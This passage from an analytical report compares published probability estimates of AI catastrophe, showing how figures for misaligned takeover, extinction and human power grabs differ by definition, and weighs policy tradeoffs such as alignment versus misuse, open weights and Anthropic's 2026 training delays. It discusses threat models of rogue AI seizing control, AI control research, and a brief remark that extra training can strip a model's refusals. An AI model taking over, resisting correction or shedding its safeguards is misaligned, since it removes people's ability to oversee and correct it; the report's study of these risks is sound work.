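- 4% for a group of people who deliberately take over the world with AI
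- 1% for a rogue AI system that kills everyone
- 0.2% for people who take over with AI and cause extinction in the process

Wildeford's estimates sum to 25.2%, although he has since revised the total to 22%. Either figure is about half of Christiano's 46%. The ratio is similar for AI takeover, which Wildeford puts at 14% and Christiano at 22%. They differ far more on mass death, with Wildeford giving 1.2% to extinction through AI and Christiano giving 20% to the death of most people. Some of that difference arises because Wildeford's figure requires everyone to die and Christiano's only more than half, but Wildeford also seems to think it far more likely than Christiano does that a rogue system would keep people alive.

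Most estimates don't include an equivalent of Wildeford's 7% for the abuse of animals and digital minds. People might be free, numerous and content in a future with such abuse. Someone who counts only harm to people would therefore subtract the 7%, which would lower Wildeford's original total to about 18%.

A person's p(doom) can also leave out most of the AI risk they see. One contributor to an online discussion defined the term as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and gave 2.6%. The same person gave about 8% to AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The p(doom) alone is therefore about a quarter of the total. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, avoided this problem in October 2026 by giving a range of 5% to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. In 2023 he had given a 2% chance that the race to build generative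 AI would play a central causal role in human extinction, which is a much narrower event.

Lists of estimates often omit limits on which outcomes an estimate covers. *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that Rohin Shah's estimate covers only "adversarial optimization against humans", which is roughly what this report calls misalignment. None of Shah's three entries in the AI Impacts list mentions that limit. One of them, at 5%, is labelled "AI-induced existential risk", which a reader would naturally take to include misuse.

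### The figures that went round the world in September 2026

These comparisons mostly interested specialists until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, one of the events behind Franzen's column. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He added that AI could kill all humans, and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

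Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and many people were apparently learning for the first time that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hubinger's estimate alongside those of Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. It also quoted a warning from Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board.

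| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Cause | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | All humans killed | AI; role of human users not specified | Within a decade | None stated |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | AI; role of human users not specified | Not specified | None stated |
| Musk | Up to 20% | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | None stated |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not specified | Not specified | None stated |
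| Christiano, 2026 | None | Permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | Superintelligent AI | Not specified | People build it without more robust alignment |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI systems govern the world | AI systems that don't share human values | Nearly all within ten years of powerful AI | People make realistic efforts to prevent it |

*The 2026 row for Christiano and the rows above it follow the statements as Axios reported them, and Hubinger's own post. The last row is his earlier estimate, for comparison.*

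Amodei's 25% is more than twice the figure given by Hubinger, who works for him, but the two estimates cover different outcomes. Amodei estimated the chance of things going really badly, which might include dictatorship and economic disruption, both covered in his essay on the dangers of AI, as well as the human extinction within a decade that Hubinger estimated. If two fifths of Amodei's 25% were for extinction within a decade, he would give that outcome about 10% and the two would nearly agree, but we can't tell from their figures alone whether they do.

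Hinton's range resembles Hubinger's, but comparing them requires knowing what period Hinton's covers. If it covers a century, Hubinger is much more pessimistic about the next ten years. Hinton's range also depends on how much he defers to other people, which is separate from the outcome, cause, period and condition. In June 2024 he put his independent impression above 50%, and said that allowing for other people's views brought his estimate down to 10% to 20%. Two people who judge the evidence identically could therefore publish very different numbers if only one of them defers to colleagues.

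The answers that Scribner (2026) collected in *Here's how AI could kill us all* ranged from 99.99%, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Different definitions of doom probably can't explain the whole gap, but we can't calculate how much they explain without a stated outcome for each answer.

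Christiano wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. "Expect" suggests more than 50%, but only if that condition holds, so his warning isn't necessarily a much higher estimate than the one he gave in 2023. He had already given about 50% then for a takeover if nobody tried to prevent one. His new condition allows for some effort that falls short, so he may well have become more worried, but we can't tell from the two statements by how much.

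Some reports changed Hubinger's estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which his post did not contain. With that condition, the figure would apply only if safeguards were inadequate, and his estimate for the actual future could be far lower. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then described the figure as a chance of destruction by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 3 or 4 percentage points would fall by the end of 2030, so that deadline makes Hubinger sound two or three times as pessimistic as he was.

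Shendruk also defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and listed Amodei at 10% to 25%. A reader would conclude that Amodei gave those odds for extinction, but he spoke of things going badly, which doesn't necessarily mean that everyone dies.

### Gowers and the meaning of x-risk

The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers defined the outcome more carefully. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, October 2026), he uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. He had previously worried more about climate change. He wrote the piece to encourage people to examine the arguments, not to persuade them of a particular figure. He notes that in some circles, a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position.

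That statement can be compared directly with Hubinger's because both concern the same outcome. Its period is half as long and its probability is up to three times as high, so someone who holds the 30% view is clearly more pessimistic than someone who gives 10% over a decade. But Hubinger's "over 10%" has no upper limit, so he might hold the 30% view himself.

The fixed meaning also makes it possible to calculate the expected number of lives saved. Gowers writes that if mathematicians reduced the risk by 0.1%, this number would exceed eight million, since more than eight billion people are alive. The same reduction in Christiano's 46% would not correspond to a definite number of lives saved, because most people survive in more than half of those futures.

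Other writers use "x-risk" very differently. In one online discussion, a participant argued that p(doom) could be 20% while x-risk was 90% to 98%, because x-risk also covered futures in which people kept the solar system but AI systems took the rest of the reachable universe. By Bostrom's definition, such a loss of potential could count as existential even if everyone lived well. Another participant had always used the terms the other way round, with "x-risk" meaning extinction and "doom" meaning a bad future that people might survive.

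### Whether to stop using p(doom)

Isaac King argued in January 2024 that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should stop using the term. His first objection is that it refers to too many things. People who don't say whether they are arguing about AI taking over or about it then killing everyone will misunderstand each other. King recommends describing the exact class of events when talking to someone comfortable with probabilities.

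He would avoid numbers with everyone else, because most people find explicit probabilities odd and may reject both the numbers and the unfamiliar danger they describe. He also thinks that p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which makes it easy for opponents to dismiss a whole group as "doomers". *Varieties of Doom* recounts formerly giving 12% in private, with the caveat that doom mixed several concepts, and then finding that anything above 10% was supposed to make a person a doomer with no choice about what to do.

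King suggested saying instead that AI is risky, or that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology. A commenter objected that such phrases invite the reply that every technology is risky and people are still here, and saw no way to answer that without probabilities. King replied that the other person would then have been the one to bring up probabilities. The case for using probabilities still has some force, because "risky" can describe both a 0.1% danger and a 50% one, which call for very different responses.

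The events of September 2026 accidentally tested both approaches. Coxon's accusation that AI companies were gambling with people's lives used almost the words King had recommended, and it spread widely. Axios considered the warning far more explosive once Hubinger had backed it. His 10% estimate may have contributed, but so may his position at Anthropic and his plain statement that AI could kill all humans, so the episode can't show which mattered most. It does weaken King's worry that probabilities are too strange to alarm the public, because almost anyone without training in statistics could understand Axios's comparison. It likened 10% to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

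Defining the outcome precisely does not make an estimate reliable. Shendruk calls p(doom) a hunch with a percent sign, and Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no special evidence or models to make their guesses more credible than anyone else's. These objections would apply equally to estimates for Gowers's narrow question.

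An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still rule out some values. In the discussion of King's post, one reader complained that such an estimate covers everything from no danger to certain death. Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1%, and odds ten times higher are 10 to 9, or about 53%. This range is wide, but it excludes both the median sceptic's final 0.12% for existential catastrophe in the 2023 study and Yampolskiy's 99.99%. It is unknown whether forecasters are accurate even to within a factor of ten.

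*Michael Nielsen's notes on existential risk* argues instead that asking for a probability of doom is badly misleading because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. One defender of the question compares it to asking during a war whether one's side will win. The answer depends on what people do, but they still want to know, partly so they can decide what to do next. Generals who hear they will probably lose can change their plans, but they need to know whether the forecast already assumes they will do so.

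## Where the category changes which policy is favoured

Two people who agree on the total risk of an AI catastrophe can disagree about policy because they divide that risk differently between categories. Suppose, with invented figures, that Maria and Noah both put the risk at 20%. Maria attributes 16 percentage points to misaligned takeover and 4 to people seizing power with AI, while Noah reverses those figures. A new technique makes AI systems follow their operators more faithfully, which halves the risk of a takeover but raises the risk of a power grab by half. Maria's total falls to 14% and Noah's rises to 26%, so she should want companies to adopt the technique and he should want them not to.

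### When obedience is the danger

Some real techniques may work this way. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about AGI, defined as AI that surpasses people in virtually all mental abilities. An AGI that doesn't share its designers' goals may take power for itself. One that does share them may give the people who control it far more power than any existing technology could, and probably nobody can be trusted with that much.

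The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the second danger follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that a system is always aligned with some group, and if that group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside it for the system to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over without being obedient enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Whether alignment research increases misuse therefore depends on the techniques people use.

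In learning from feedback, people or another AI model rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that rate well. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Both methods let whoever uses them, not only the original developer, choose how a model behaves. A little further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders have only if somebody publishes or steals them.

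Other safety goals involve a similar tradeoff. Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals, but a usurper can then change those goals too. Making a system less able to act independently lowers the risk that it will take over, but also removes a possible obstacle to misuse, since a highly capable agent that wanted to resist misuse would probably succeed.

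Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see two technical ways to reduce the tradeoff. Robustness research is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable, so that cleverly written prompts can't get around its safeguards. AI control research is meant to keep a system safe even if it is working against its developers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also call for research into techniques that prevent a takeover without giving anyone detailed control over what a system does.

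Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue mainly that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could steer the system. This is convincing, but it compares aligned systems with completely unaligned ones. Companies will train their models to follow instructions anyway, because customers pay for useful ones. A safety researcher needs to know how much misuse the next improvement in alignment would add, and they give no figures. One commenter on *The Alignment Trap*, a forum post about the same tension, argued that at least one company will advance about as fast as it can, so better control is almost pure gain against catastrophes in which control fails. The commenter still considered the tradeoff real and suspected that it would soon become tight.

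Robustness also seems a less complete solution than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest. It stops outsiders from redirecting a system, but it protects whatever goals the system already has. If the head of a company has given the system a hidden loyalty, robustness could make that loyalty harder to remove. Robustness is therefore more useful against a terrorist who tries to manipulate the system with prompts than against misuse by its designers, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the most straightforward scenario.

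They don't want researchers to give up on alignment. It may be worth pursuing even if it inevitably makes misuse more likely, depending on how much each risk changes and how bad each outcome would be.

### Whether a human dictator would be worse

Adding Maria's and Noah's percentages treats an AI takeover and a human dictatorship as equally bad. Tom Davidson questions that assumption in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a revised version of rough notes he posted in January 2025. He asks which would be worse if it happened, leaving aside which is more likely.

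Davidson thinks current AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than people, because training rewards these traits, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. Developers can also watch a model far more closely than a society can watch a person. Someone willing to seize the whole world is probably worse than the average person and might be sadistic or vengeful. An AI system seems less likely to be either. A system able to take over would also be too capable to make many disastrous mistakes, though a dictator who followed AI advice might avoid them too.

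Davidson also gave reasons to think an AI takeover would be worse than a human one. An AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed, and the system's values could be much stranger than a person's. Most people at least care about things like friendship and pleasure. Future systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks, which reward steady progress and efficiency more than kindness. A dictator who already had unlimited wealth and power would also have less reason to mistreat people. On balance, Davidson leaned towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

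Replying to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Evan Hubinger wrote that the claim was correct if alignment is easy but incorrect if it is hard. He expected companies to rely more on training that rewards results, which he thought would make alignment harder. Another commenter argued that an AI takeover was much more likely to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead, and that people living under a dictator could still hope for something better. Someone else answered that no ruler has ever had as much power as one who could replace anyone with a machine. They argued that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, while a ruler who didn't might kill more than 95% of humanity.

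In *How to make the future better*, a separate discussion, one participant thought that seizing the world with AI might take more technical foresight and less desire to dominate than past seizures of power did, so the dictator's values might be no worse than average. But another worried that extreme concentration of power would hold back moral progress, because people would no longer have to defend their views to each other.

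The evidence for either side is thin. A chatbot's good behaviour while people can still switch it off is weak evidence of what a system would do after taking over, and historical dictators all needed human helpers, so they may be a poor guide to a dictator who has AI. The argument about extinction seems the strongest reply to Davidson, at least for anyone who thinks survival under a bad ruler leaves some chance of recovery.

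The comparison can still change a decision. Suppose a technique removes 5 points of takeover risk and adds 4 points of dictatorship risk. The total falls by one point, so someone who considers the outcomes equally bad should support the technique. Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be one and a half times as bad as a takeover should oppose it, because the added 4 points then count as 6.

One commenter on Davidson's notes suggested guarding AI models better against theft, which avoids this choice. Anyone able and willing to steal a leading model from a large company or a government would probably make a worse ruler than most, and better security would also lower the risk of an AI takeover.

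### Who should have the most capable models

A thief would need the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter the model. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. But if every leading developer keeps its weights secret, a few companies will control the most powerful systems.

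Whether to publish a model's weights can divide people who both worry mainly about misuse. Suppose Olga and Paul each put the risk from misuse at 10%. Olga attributes 8 percentage points to terrorism and 2 to coups, and Paul does the reverse. If publishing weights doubled the risk of terrorism and halved the risk of a coup, Olga's total would rise to 17% and Paul's would fall to 8%. An estimate for misuse as a whole is therefore not enough to determine which policy each should support.

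*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues for Paul's side, on the grounds that restrictions would leave humanity's most powerful technology to groups rich enough to train their own models or unscrupulous enough to steal them. Such groups could become more powerful than any state, and large differences in power have often led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* supports Olga's side, arguing that openness would lead to the concentrated power it is meant to prevent. If everybody had AI that could help design new superweapons, preventing an attack would seem to require watching everybody, and whoever did the watching would hold that power. This argument is persuasive only if attacking remains much easier than defending.

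Publishing weights probably helps a terrorist more reliably than it helps people resist a coup. A terrorist may need only one copy of a model, while people resisting a coup would need systems about as good as the plotters' and enough computers to run them on a large scale. Someone would also have to keep paying for competitive open models. According to *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, private markets will probably fund too few of them, because the returns are uncertain and training is increasingly unaffordable. But publishing weights also lets independent researchers study the models, which may help with alignment and could help them find a hidden loyalty. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the overall effect of publishing powerful models very uncertain.

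People can also share knowledge of a model without sharing the model itself. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, whose author admits to having once underrated the danger of concentrated power, proposes a compromise in which the public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making decisions about them. Outside scientists could do alignment research on the latest models, but terrorists would not get the weights. This would make a coup harder to prepare in secret, though people who learned of a plot might still be unable to stop it.

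### Anthropic's two delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced two delays aimed at different risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them, while whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

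Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models.

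News reports did not always distinguish a delay to training from a delay to release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, correctly reported a six-week delay to training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to a model's public release. A reader of Johnson's report could think that Anthropic had taken one step against AI risk in general, although only the work on securing the weights clearly addresses both misuse and misalignment.

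Neither delay is mainly about power grabs, and the pause on release could make a power grab slightly easier. While the public waits, the company's own staff may have models nobody else can use, and Forethought's report on coups describes this kind of exclusive access as an advantage. Two other steps work against this. Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it has given outside evaluators, including METR, access similar to an employee's. Someone with Noah's worries should care more about those evaluators than about the filters.

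In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group's model predicts that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and become able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later.

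These forecasts estimate how much later the capabilities will arrive, not how much safer the models will become. People who fear that society will adapt too slowly gain almost nothing from three extra days, but those who fear that a rival state will steal the weights could gain a lot if Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure them.

### Measures that help with several risks

A longer slowdown could reduce nearly all of these risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the announcement, Amodei (2026) lists loss of control, misuse and economic disruption together, and argues that slower progress would give risk prevention time to keep up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures "uniform improvements" if they reduce the risk of either takeover or misuse without increasing the other. Their candidates include easing the race between developers, independent risk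 assessments before deployment and clearer liability for harm. If a measure cut every risk by a quarter, Maria's and Noah's totals would both fall from 20% to 15%, and they could support it without agreeing on which danger was greater.

The category can still matter if only one country slows down. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Someone who mainly fears a foreign dictatorship might therefore reject a national pause that someone who mainly fears misalignment would welcome. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but accepts that such trade-offs could outweigh the benefits of the available options for restraint, even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

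Lifland and colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China. A binding slowdown that both countries could verify would remove much of the objection about authoritarian states, so Maria and Noah could both support it, for different reasons.
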